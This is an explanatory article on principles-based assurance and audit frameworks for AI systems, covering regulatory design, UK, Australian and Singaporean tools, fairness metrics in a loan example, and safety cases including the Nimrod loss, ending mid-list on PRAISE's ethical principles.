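# Principles-based assurance frameworks for AI systems

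## Principles, rules, assurance and audit

A principles-based assurance framework is a method for checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets broad aims such as fairness or safety. Whoever writes the framework states the aims. The organisation that builds or uses the system chooses how to meet them and must then produce evidence that it succeeded. Under a rules-based regime, an authority sets the required steps in advance and inspectors check that firms took them.

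Regulators used this approach before it was applied to AI. In *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a review for the British government, Decker (2018) found elements of it in the UK's regulation of utilities, workplace safety and financial services. He attributed its appeal partly to a wish to lighten the burden on business and partly to the hope that firms with more freedom would find better ways to comply.

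### Rules and principles

A rule is a specific instruction, and an inspector can check whether people follow it without much judgement. A principle is a broad statement of what people must achieve, and it leaves the means open. In the usual example, a rule forbids motorway drivers from exceeding 70 miles per hour, while a principle requires them to drive at a reasonable speed.

Officials decided what safety requires when they drafted the speed limit, so the driver only has to read the speedometer and the police only have to measure the car's speed. Under the principle, the driver decides what is safe in the current rain and traffic, and a police officer then has to judge whether that decision was a good one. A driver doing 69 in thick fog has complied with the speed limit. Decker points out that, awkwardly, once the rule exists, nobody has to ask whether 70 was a safe speed in the conditions.

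Kaplow's (1992) economic analysis of legal commands, *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by whether a law gets its content before or after people act, and treats the law's complexity as a separate question. Standards in this legal sense are close to principles, whereas the technical standards that bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish are agreed and often detailed ways of doing things.

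*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between principles and rules to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It gives as an example of a principle that such systems should be safe and secure, and as an example of a rule that a developer must evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. That rule is still fairly loose, since a developer could satisfy it with a weak test. The paper also gives a tighter version that names the evaluation protocol. The difference between principles and rules is therefore one of degree, and requirements within the same law can vary in how specific they are.

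Principles-based regulation relies mainly on broad duties, which firms interpret first, and the regulator judges compliance case by case. Rules-based regulation relies mainly on detailed requirements that the authority sets in advance. In general, rules offer more certainty and principles adapt more easily.

### Four ways to write a requirement

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sorts regulations more finely, by whether they command an action (means) or a result (ends) and whether they target one contributor to the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* applies these two distinctions to safety regulation of high-hazard industries in the United States. Combining the distinctions gives four regulatory designs.

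| | Means: take or avoid an action | Ends: reach or avoid a result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: one cause of the problem | Prescriptive | Performance-based |
| Broad: the problem as a whole | Management-based | General duty or liability |

Parts of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 are prescriptive. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI, and Article 10 governs the statistical properties of the data that developers may use to train some systems. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) are wary of relying on prescriptive rules for AI. They argue that banning racial variables may not prevent discrimination, because a model can learn to discriminate from zip codes instead.

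They give car brakes as an example of where a performance-based requirement would suit. A regulator can reasonably expect an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other braking system, whatever software it uses. This works because brakes have one function. Such a test is much harder to write for a general-purpose model, which people use for tasks as different as coding and answering medical questions.

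Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation. It would require an AI company to set up its own system for managing risk, with people supervising the model through training, validation and testing. The regulator checks that the company has adequate plans and follows them but, as Decker notes, does not assess the plans' results.

A general duty specifies the outcome directly. If a legislature enacted "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", that would be a general duty. So would a law that made a company pay whenever its self-driving car killed someone, but gave no instructions about sensors or testing.

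An accident in Arizona in 2018, in which an autonomous vehicle killed a woman crossing the road at night, helps show how much each design covers. In Coglianese and Crum's account, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The human monitor was allegedly watching television on her phone. A test of the brakes would have detected neither failure. A duty to analyse risks might have caught both, provided that somebody at the company considered that monitors might get bored. Liability covers whatever goes wrong, but the company pays only after somebody has died, and it has to work out the precautions itself.

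A principles-based assurance framework sits in the bottom row of the grid. The principle reads like a general duty, and the demand for evidence adds management-based work, since the organisation has to look for its own risks and keep records that others can inspect. Scholars disagree on the labels. Schuett and colleagues list "performance-based" and "management-based" among other names for principle-based regulation, while Decker keeps management-based regulation separate because it concerns process rather than results. Decker's distinction seems worth keeping, since a company can follow an exemplary process and still make a harmful product.

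Real regimes mix these designs. Alongside its bans, the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is management-based, and to report serious incidents, which is prescriptive. Decker found that purely principles-based or rules-based regimes are rare in any field. Regulators supplement principles with guidance and "safe harbours" (methods they promise to accept as compliance), and they attach exceptions to rules. The mix also changes over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements, then moved towards principles from the 1990s after concluding that the old rules were burdensome and had not prevented major accidents. Any comparison of "principles" with "rules" is therefore between regimes that lean one way or the other.

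### Assurance and audit

However a regulator words a requirement, someone has to check whether a particular system meets it. Assurance means measuring and evaluating a system or organisation, and communicating the result, so that others can have justified confidence in it. According to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the term came from accountancy. Measuring means gathering data on how the system behaves and documents about its design. Evaluating means comparing that material with benchmarks and assessing the risks. The result might be communicated in a report, a dashboard or, eventually, a certificate.

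An audit is a narrower exercise in which an auditor examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and reaches a finding. In the guide's hypothetical example, a growing company has trained its own AI system to sift job applicants and hires an outside auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with staff, obtains access to the data and the system, and measures what the system does with applicants. The auditor finds that the system is more likely to pass people who live in a certain area. This might introduce bias, because a home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

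To get from a measurement to a finding, an auditor needs a criterion, which is a testable statement of what a principle requires in a particular use. "Be fair" is not testable, but "Applicants from different ethnic groups should pass the sift at rates within five percentage points of each other" is, although somebody has to justify the choice of five. The guide says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and it lists "Is some bias acceptable?" among the questions that product standards should help an organisation to settle.

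Plenty of assurance involves no audit. In another of the guide's invented cases, an online education company holds workshops where staff can raise concerns about AI-personalised videos, follows up with questionnaires, and then ranks the risks in an internal report, with no pass or fail result. The guide recommends qualitative work of this kind where uncertainty is high, and measurement where a metric or legal requirement is clear. Its other techniques include conformity assessment, which is a formal and often compulsory check that a product meets specified requirements, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof. Some organisations instead write an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for a claim about the system.

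*Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, Thinks Insight & Strategy's research for the UK government, started from the problem that organisations can mean different things by the same assurance term. When a company announces that it has "audited" a model, readers therefore need to know what criteria it used.

### Who does the checking

The developer of an AI model or system is the organisation that builds it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, while a company that sifts job applicants with its own software is both. The distinction matters for evidence because developers and deployers usually know different things. A developer can inspect the training data and change the model, while a deployer such as a hospital knows its patients, the staff who act on the output, and what happens when somebody complains. Even sound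 test results from a developer may be a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test data.

An organisation that builds or uses an AI system can assess itself. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* includes firms that develop AI among those that can carry out assurance. Third-party assurance comes from a body that neither built nor uses the system. Internal assessors have better access than third parties, but they have an obvious interest in a good result. Third parties generally need the client's cooperation and are often paid by the client, although they have no stake in the product.

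An auditor can also lose its independence over time. In the guide's recruitment case, the auditor goes on to help the developers fix the system. This is useful to the company, but if the same auditor returned the next year, it would be assessing its own work. One safeguard is accreditation. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the country's sole national accreditation body, attests to the competence and impartiality of assessors, though conflicts of interest prevent it from accrediting firms that sell "assurance as a service".

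### From ethics principles to demands for proof

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and international bodies published many statements of AI ethics. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted its version in 2019. These statements tended to list similar principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, but contained much less about how an outsider could check whether an organisation followed them. Endorsing principles is easy, and even sincere commitment does little to ensure that an organisation follows them. A company can believe in fairness without knowing that its software rejects applicants because of where they live.

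The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy), built on the OECD's list. It set out five principles for every sector of the economy:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and organisations should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: the relevant people should know when and why an organisation uses AI, and be able to understand how it reaches decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
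- Fairness: AI systems should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: organisations should oversee the supply and use of AI, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: where appropriate, people should be able to contest a decision that harms them or creates a material risk of harm.

The government initially chose not to put these principles into law. Existing regulators would interpret them, each in its own field, so a shop's chatbot would face different demands from a similar one used in medical diagnosis. Ministers expected to legally require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but only if monitoring showed a need. They created no new rights to redress, which makes the fifth principle weaker than its wording suggests.

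Because the principles are so open, organisations need a way to show that actual systems meet them. The white paper envisaged that organisations would document key decisions, carry out impact assessments and, where appropriate, allow audits. The 2024 guide describes the principles as the "what" and assurance techniques and technical standards as the "how". The white paper's definition of "AI supplier" includes anyone with a role in developing, deploying, maintaining or selling a system, so the term covers many deployers as well as developers.

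### Three questions about effectiveness

The government also promised to monitor how effective the principles were. "Effective" could mean, among other things, that organisations follow the framework, that it detects problems, or that it reduces harm and preserves benefit.

In the recruitment software example, an investigator can check whether the company follows the framework by finding out whether it commissioned the audit, kept the records and put somebody in charge. Measuring detection requires test cases where the investigator already knows whether the software disfavours some applicants. The investigator can then count how often auditors notice the problem when it exists and how often they raise the alarm over software that is fine. Measuring harm and benefit requires finding out whether fewer applicants lose out unfairly than would have without the framework, and whether the software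 still helps the company screen applicants.

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The company might complete every form while its auditor misses the bias, or the auditor might find the bias and the managers ignore the report. The managers might even scrap the software and go back to human recruiters who are no fairer. That last possibility is a reason to count lost benefits as well as harms. Regulators made a similar point to the UK government, saying that a risk assessment should include the downsides of failing to use AI.

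Harm and benefit are also the hardest to study, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise. Decker (2015) found little work that systematically compared how principles and rules perform, and reported that commentators worried governments often chose one or the other without much critical assessment.

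## How assurance tools turn principles into questions, tests and records

Most tools for assuring AI follow the same steps. Somebody states a principle, translates it into a criterion for a particular use, and writes a question or test to check whether the system meets that criterion. Somebody then reaches a verdict using the answers as evidence, and somebody else, usually a manager, decides what to do in response.

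Suppose a bank's loan-screening software approves 60% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.75.

| Step | In the loan example | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Lending should be fair | A government, a standards body or the bank's board |
| Criterion | The ratio of approval rates should be at least 0.80 | The bank, perhaps with help from a regulator or auditor |
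| Question or test | What share of each group does the software approve? | The bank's data scientists or an outside tester |
| Evidence | 60% and 45%, with a record of the data and software version | Whoever ran the test |
| Verdict | The software misses the criterion | An internal reviewer or an auditor |
| Action | Change, restrict or withdraw the software, or justify keeping it | The bank's managers |

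A data scientist can calculate the 0.75 in a minute. The other steps take more judgement, particularly the bank's choice of 0.80.

The UK government's cross-departmental testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, similarly separates testing, which generates evidence, from evaluation, which interprets that evidence in context, and assurance, which gives people confidence in the system. The framework has 11 principles of its own. According to *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a blog post from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), its developers did not settle on a single way of testing, because a chatbot and a predictive model need different tests.

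Assurance tools vary in how many of these steps they settle in advance and how many they leave to the organisation.

### Australia's framework for government

Australia's federal, state and territory governments settled the principles and left most of the other steps open. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), now at version 1.0, covers AI that public bodies build, buy or use. It starts from eight ethics principles that date from 2019:

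- human, societal and environmental wellbeing
- human-centred values
- fairness
- privacy protection and security
- reliability and safety
- transparency and explainability
- contestability
- accountability

Agencies need five "cornerstones" to apply the principles. On governance, AI projects should be led by policy or business staff, with support from technologists. Data governance covers the quality and handling of data. A risk-based approach means more scrutiny for riskier uses. Agencies should also follow technical standards where practical and, in procurement, consider requiring proof of performance testing in their contracts.

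The framework then lists 27 practices under the eight principles. Four use the word "will" to commit governments to obeying existing law on human rights, discrimination, privacy and administrative decisions. Almost all the others use "should", and agencies can skip some practices when the risks are low.

Agencies have no standard form to fill in. Under the first practice, an agency documents the system's purpose, expected outcomes and risks. It also considers whether there is a clear public benefit, what the non-AI alternatives are, and whether AI is preferable to them. Officials later assess whether the benefits outweigh the risks. This is a better treatment of benefits than in most tools, because the agency has to think about them before anyone builds or buys the system.

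Officials also consider the expected benefits when they define "fairness", which they do separately for each use, along with the potential impacts and the vulnerabilities of the groups affected. If the bank in the example were a government loan scheme, its officials would have to decide what a fair approval rate meant, because the framework does not specify a number. They could still use software whose decisions were hard to explain if they thought the benefits justified it, but they would have to record their reasons and supervise it more closely.

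Agencies should be ready to switch a system off quickly when they find a problem they cannot resolve, such as a data breach, unauthorised access or a compromised system. A ratio of 0.75 is a different sort of problem, and an agency would have to decide for itself whether it was serious enough to switch the system off.

Under the framework, agencies should tell people when AI affects them, give them a way to object, and keep a register of AI uses, purposes and limitations. They should also keep records of decisions and testing that outsiders could scrutinise. However, they do not have to publish their assessments, and they need only consider external review of high-risk systems.

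Individual governments are supposed to fill in the detail. New South Wales had already introduced a compulsory self-assessment in 2022. The Australian Government's *Statement 27* contains numbered criteria that federal agencies "must" meet. Criterion 95 requires people to check that the tests themselves are correct and complete. Criterion 96 requires performance tests against pre-defined metrics, including tests for fairness and bias, and further criteria cover human control and explainability. These criteria are much closer to rules, but somebody still has to define the metrics before an agency can test against them.

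### The UK's list of techniques

The UK government's 2024 guide offers six techniques to choose from: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification. Organisations choose a combination to suit the system, with fewer techniques for low-risk uses, and what they fill in depends on that choice.

An impact assessment is the broadest of these tools. In one of the guide's hypothetical cases, a waste company that wants to sort rubbish with AI adapts a questionnaire from a public toolkit. Its staff describe why they want the system and how it might affect the environment, fairness, transparency and inclusion. They then publish a report with the results and steps to reduce the harms.

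A compliance audit is narrower. For example, a manufacturer that plans to export might hire an outside firm to check its products and processes against company policy and foreign law. Formal verification is narrower still. A bank might have consultants use mathematical methods to check whether an updated mortgage model satisfies key requirements before staff start using it. The result can be very strong, but it covers only the requirements the bank wrote down. If the bank forgot to specify anything about approval rates, the consultants could verify the model and still miss a gap in those rates between groups.

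The criteria also come from different sources. An accredited body can assess a company's internal governance against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and an outside auditor can check data protection against UK law. A company that wants to understand the risks of a system it is buying might instead assess itself against a commercial framework or toolkit. All three count as assurance, but a company has much more freedom to choose its toolkit than the data protection law it is checked against, so it could choose a toolkit that is easy to satisfy.

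Only some assurance techniques record a system's benefits. The guide's risk assessment explores potential benefits as well as costs, and its impact assessment covers the reasons for using the system. Its example of a bias audit covers neither. A bank that commissioned only a bias audit could have a precise figure for the gap between two groups but no record of how many people got loans because of the software.

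Some companies do record benefits. techUK's *Ethics in Action* (2024), a trade association's collection of techniques and examples, describes workshops that the IT company Kainos ran for defence AI projects. A data ethicist guided the teams in listing potential benefits, harms and ways to reduce the harms. For instance, they considered what could go wrong if somebody used a system in a setting its designers had not intended. The teams returned to the list later, and it typically influenced what they tested. A trade association is likely to pick flattering examples, so this is better evidence that such workshops are feasible than that they are common or make systems safer.

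When a system does badly, the guide suggests correcting the algorithm, improving internal processes or giving the public a simple way to appeal. Conformity assessment has the firmest consequences, since a product that fails should not get its certificate. With the other tools, the client receives a report and decides what to do. Outsiders might see a certificate or a published impact assessment, but the guide does not require companies to release audit findings.

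According to the guide, most bias audits measure only technical or statistical notions of fairness. The guide also describes a government-funded competition to develop methods that account for social context as well.

### AI Verify's checks and tests

Singapore's AI Verify goes furthest in giving companies something to fill in. It combines a long questionnaire about how a company manages its AI with software that tests the AI itself. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, publishes it. The first version, from 2022, covered traditional AI, such as models that predict whether borrowers will default. The current version, from May 2025, also covers generative AI.

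The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* sets out the questionnaire in four levels. Each of 11 principles leads to outcomes, each outcome to processes the company should carry out, and each process to evidence that it did so. For every process, the company ticks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can explain its answer in a text box. The foundation's website lists 106 of these checks.

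One fairness outcome, for example, is a mechanism for flagging bias, discrimination or poor performance. The process is to monitor the system after launch for actual harms and for breaches of the company's fairness thresholds. The evidence is internal documentation of that monitoring and of feedback from the people affected. Other checks cover whether the company has identified sensitive features such as race and gender, and whether it has consulted affected communities, where feasible, about the correct definition of fairness.

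A "yes" means that the company has documents showing that it carried out the process, not that the system is fair. The bank could truthfully tick "yes" for monitoring even if the monitoring showed a ratio of 0.75 every month.

The technical tests partly make up for this. For traditional AI, they cover fairness, explainability and robustness (whether the model copes with unexpected inputs). The AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* describes them as "black-box" tests, which assess a model by its outputs rather than its inner workings. The company supplies the model and the test data. It can then combine the test results and questionnaire answers in a report, using a template or its own layout. To limit cherry-picking, only unmodified reports that follow the framework count as official "AI Verify Reports".

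The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a mock-up of the final report for an invented company whose model predicts loan defaults. It is based on an earlier version of AI Verify with 85 checks. The company answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. Among other gaps, it had no process for testing for bias throughout the system's life and had not assessed its tolerance for residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

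The toolkit has no pass mark. For each "no", the company should consider whether it faces a risk and periodically review whether its reason for skipping the process still holds. The company gave no reason in the explainability section, and the toolkit still produced the report. The current version does suggest that companies refer serious gaps in their controls to senior management or an AI governance committee. It also includes checks for incident plans and a manual for deactivating the model.

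The summary page in the sample lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run", which means that the software finished running them, not that the model did well. In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 26% when the toolkit altered the data. The model has only two answers to choose from, so random guessing would also be expected to score about 50%.

For the fairness test, the company chose its own two metrics, which measure how often predictions are right or wrong. The differences between genders were small, at most four percentage points. If the company considers such a gap acceptable, the report recommends no further action. The model also used race and age as inputs, but the company tested only gender. This example is a mock-up, so it isn't evidence of how real companies behave, though a real company could make the same choice.

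AI Verify covers benefits and alternatives to some extent. One check in the current version is for an impact assessment that compares AI with non-AI approaches, including the resources needed to manage the risks. Others are for evidence that the company has considered the effects on individuals, society and the environment. But the checks give the company no method for weighing benefits against harms.

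A company can assess itself or bring in an outside assessor. In a self-assessment, the reviewers should not be the people who train and deploy the model. The framework encourages companies to share reports with users and authorities, but its use is voluntary and companies can withhold a bad report. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the foundation's 2025 pilot, which paired deployers with specialist testing firms.

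### Ethics-based auditing

Ethics-based auditing is a general method that can use any of the techniques above. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's present or past behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity can be a person, a department or a technical system. Mökander's 2023 doctoral thesis, which has the same title, tightened the wording to "predefined ethics principles".

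The principles need to be predefined because a company that chooses them after seeing the results can usually find some that it meets. Mökander and his co-authors call this mixing and matching "ethics shopping". They accept any list of principles that is coherent and that the organisation can justify. They also assume that the organisation already obeys the law, so the audit concerns what the organisation ought to do beyond what the law requires.

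They recommend combining three kinds of audit. At the bank, a functionality audit would look at the reasons behind the software's decisions, a code audit would review the program itself, and an impact audit would measure what happens to applicants.

They found that existing frameworks largely converge on an eight-step procedure, which the Information Accountability Foundation had summarised:

1. Describe the purpose of the system.
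2. Define the standards or criteria for judging it.
3. Disclose the process, including the data and the parties involved.
4. Assess the impact on individuals, communities and the environment.
5. Evaluate whether the benefits and the mitigated risks justify using the system.
6. Determine how reliable, safe and transparent it is.
7. Document the results.
8. Review it all periodically.

The fifth step includes benefits directly in the audit. The audit also considers alternatives, because Mökander and colleagues argue that nobody can call a system's output biased or erroneous without some knowledge of what else was available.

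The company's managers remain responsible for making the system ethically sound. They give the auditor documents, access and claims about the system. The auditor checks the claims and makes sure the records are good enough to answer questions from a public authority or someone the system has rejected. The auditor may be a department of the same company, provided it is outside the normal chain of command.

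An audit of this kind gives managers information but no instructions for acting on it. Mökander and colleagues want proportionate sanctions for people who breach ethical norms. They also suggest that when a system fails, both its owner and its auditor should lose their licences, to discourage auditors from being lenient with clients. This would be a strong incentive, but regulators would first have to create the licences.

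Authorised auditors would examine sensitive material, while the public would learn only how the process worked, which definition of fairness the company had chosen, and why. This protects trade secrets and personal data but makes the verdict harder to check.

The method's proponents acknowledge that a company could adopt a weak definition of fairness and pass even a well-conducted audit against it. Auditors also depend on the company's cooperation, and some companies cheat. Volkswagen, for example, installed software in its diesel cars that manipulated their emissions during tests. Mökander's thesis adds that a vague claim to have had such an audit may create a false sense of security.

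### Is 0.75 fair?

Suppose the bank in the loan example tested its software on 1,000 applicants from each group. Even this test requires data that many lenders lack. Mökander and colleagues point out that if the bank does not know who belongs to which group, an auditor cannot tell whether the software affects the groups differently.

The bank then has to choose a measure. Suppose, unrealistically, that it knows which applicants would repay, and that there are 600 of them in group A and 450 in group B. The software approves 540 of these applicants in group A and 405 in group B. It also approves 60 people in group A and 45 in group B who would default.

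| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 60% | 45% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% |
| Good borrowers who get a loan | 90% | 90% |
| Would-be defaulters who get a loan | 15% | 8% |

The software favours group A on the first measure and treats the groups identically on the second and third. On the fourth, a bad risk in group A is nearly twice as likely to get a loan as a bad risk in group B. All four calculations are correct. Mökander and colleagues found more than six definitions of fairness in the literature, some of them mutually exclusive.

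There are decent arguments for more than one of these measures. The bank can say that it approves good borrowers at the same rate whatever their group, and that this is what a lender should do. Critics can reply that group B may contain fewer good borrowers because of past discrimination, in wages for instance, and that the software carries the disadvantage forward. The bank can count approvals, but it can only estimate the third and fourth measures because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

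If the bank chooses the ratio of approval rates, it also needs a threshold. Its software fails at the criterion's 0.80 but would pass at 0.70. The 0.80 figure resembles the "four-fifths" rule of thumb that US regulators use in employment cases, and it may not suit lending. New York City requires employers to publish similar ratios for some hiring software but sets no pass mark.

Chance also affects the ratio. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.82, so the data are compatible with a true ratio slightly above the threshold. With only 100 in each group, it would run from about 0.57 to 0.98, which is too wide to be of much use. The bank should therefore decide in advance how large a sample it needs and what to do if the result is unclear.

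A ratio can also improve in ways that harm applicants. To reach 0.80, the bank could approve 30 more people from group B or reject 38 more from group A. Rejecting more people from group A would meet the criterion without helping anybody. Approving more people from group B would also do harm, because most of the people the software rejected would default. If 10 of the extra 30 borrowers repaid, the other 20 would be left with debts and damaged credit records.

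How much weight to give wider access to credit depends heavily on what the bank would do without the software. If its staff used to approve 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the software has produced 150 more loans per 1,000 applicants in group B and raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.75. Withdrawing it on fairness grounds would hurt the group that the criterion was meant to protect. But if staff used to approve 55% and 50%, the software has produced 50 fewer loans per 1,000 applicants in group B and made the gap much worse, even though the test result is still 0.75.

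The bank can also compare the software with alternatives other than the old process. Suppose its engineers could remove postcodes from the model and get approval rates of 57% and 48%, a ratio of 0.84, with only slightly more defaults. The bank would then struggle to defend the original software merely by showing that it was better than the staff. A record of alternatives is useful mainly because it makes such comparisons possible.

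Somebody has to decide how many extra defaults are worth accepting for wider access, because no test can determine that. They should preferably decide before seeing the results, and write down their reasons. An assurance case can record those reasons, and PRAISE is a template for ethical arguments of this kind. Under all four tools above, the bank's own managers would normally decide, and they also have an interest in keeping the software running.

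If they decide that 0.75 is unacceptable, they could look for bias in the data, review the model, or adjust its outputs afterwards, as the AI Verify sample report suggests. Setting a separate cut-off for each group would close the gap most directly, but in some countries it might itself be illegal discrimination. The bank could also have staff review applicants whom the software narrowly rejected. However, the ICO's *Discrimination and bias*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, warns about "automation bias", in which reviewers assume that the AI is right and do not properly check it. If the bank adds human review, it should therefore measure the approval rates again after staff have made their decisions.

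## Assurance cases built on ethical principles

If the bank's managers keep using the loan software despite its approval ratio of 0.75, they can set out their argument and evidence in an assurance case. Because the case records each step, readers who disagree can see exactly which step they dispute. Engineers have long used assurance cases to argue that dangerous machinery is safe, and some researchers now want organisations to use them to argue that AI systems are ethically acceptable.

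### Safety cases and their notation

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Accidents helped to spread the practice. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, led to the deaths of 167 people. As a result of the public inquiry, chaired by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen, the UK formally adopted safety cases for its offshore industry, according to *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022).

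Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and each operator argues that its platform or power station meets it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases for frontier AI in their safety policies, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have sketched what some of these cases might contain.

Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams. One standard notation, which researchers at the University of York devised in the 1990s, is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The table applies GSN's main elements to the bank's software.

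| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States the claim | Using the loan software is fair to applicants |
| Context | Says what the claim covers and what its terms mean | Personal loans; "fair" means an approval ratio of at least 0.80 |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller claims add up to the goal | Consider the software's decisions, then the final decisions after staff review |
| Sub-goal | States a smaller claim | After staff review, the ratio is at least 0.80 |
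| Solution | Points to the evidence | A test on 2,000 recent applications |
| Assumption | States something the argument relies on without proof | Next year's applicants will resemble the recent ones |

The writer of an assurance case starts with the top claim and keeps splitting claims until evidence can support each one directly. A reader can work upwards from the evidence, checking at each step whether the lower claims are enough to establish the one above. If the ratio is still 0.75 after staff review, the lower claims are not enough. The bank could then change the software or argue for a different definition of fairness, but anyone who compared the two versions of the case would see what it had done.

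Evidence also needs a reason connecting it to the claim. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose work influenced GSN, called this reason a "warrant". In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) give the example of a knock at the door, which is good evidence that your friend has arrived if you were expecting them at about that time, and fairly poor evidence otherwise.

Authors can easily leave out warrants. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published argument about AI and hacking that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A model might do badly in a hacking test because the testers did not know how to bring out its full ability, so the argument needs a reason to think that they knew how.

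Engineers also reuse arguments that have worked before, in the form of argument patterns, which are templates with blanks. In one pattern for machine learning, the top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in a given context, and the team fills in the model, the context and what "interpretable" means. Even a completed case is provisional, because new evidence can undermine any of its steps.

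### The Nimrod safety case

Safety cases can go badly wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to a recent safety case, the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the loss for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He later described his findings in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The aircraft's original manufacturers took four years to produce the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled,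 including the fatal one. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together.

The Haddon-Cave review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that doing the work properly would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

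Haddon-Cave thought that the format contributed to this, and not only the people using it. Someone drawing a GSN diagram writes "the system is safe" at the top and then looks for support, which makes it easy to assume the conclusion. Haddon-Cave described many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, and had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long. Lord Cullen heard of similar problems in the rail industry when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove crash of 1999. Witnesses told him that outside consultants wrote safety cases that operators did not use, and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

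Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter, writing them in-house with a major role for front-line staff, and renaming them "Risk Cases". He agreed with the York engineers Tim Kelly and John McDermid that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". This seems like an improvement, because anyone who has to show that the risks are controlled must first list them, although the list can still omit the risk that matters. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

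Feakins and colleagues put more emphasis on timing. They want developers to start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the argument. By contrast, much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on what a developer can show just before release. Starting early should help new systems, because the team can still change the design easily. The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case could not start early, because the aircraft was already decades old, and they would have done better to ask the ground crews about fuel leaks.

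The Nimrod case shows that a bad safety case can do harm by falsely reassuring people. It is much less clear how often this happens, or how often good safety cases prevent accidents. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends safety cases against criticism from the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, but concedes that there is no rigorous evidence on how well they work. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to prove that a safety case prevented one.

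### PRAISE and its principles

McDermid is also one of the four researchers behind PRAISE (principles-based ethics assurance), a template from York that extends the assurance case from safety to ethics. Its top claim is that using a particular AI system for a particular purpose in a particular context will be ethically acceptable.

Porter and colleagues define "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The definition needs the word "reasonably" because somebody will object to almost anything. For example, a resident who dislikes the colour of a self-driving taxi would struggle to justify that objection to passengers who need the taxi to get to hospital. The definition comes from the social contract tradition in philosophy, particularly T.M. Scanlon's work on terms that nobody could reject if everyone was looking for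 terms they could justify to each other.

The claim is about use rather than design because people can misuse a well-designed system. Porter and colleagues also hold that if a company developed a system unethically, nobody can use it in an ethically acceptable way.

To support the claim, they take four principles from medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the system should benefit the people it affects.
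- Non-maleficence: it should not cause them unjustified harm.
- Respect for human autonomy: people should keep some control over their own lives.
- Justice: the balance of benefits, residual risks and limits on autonomy should be equitable across the groups affected.

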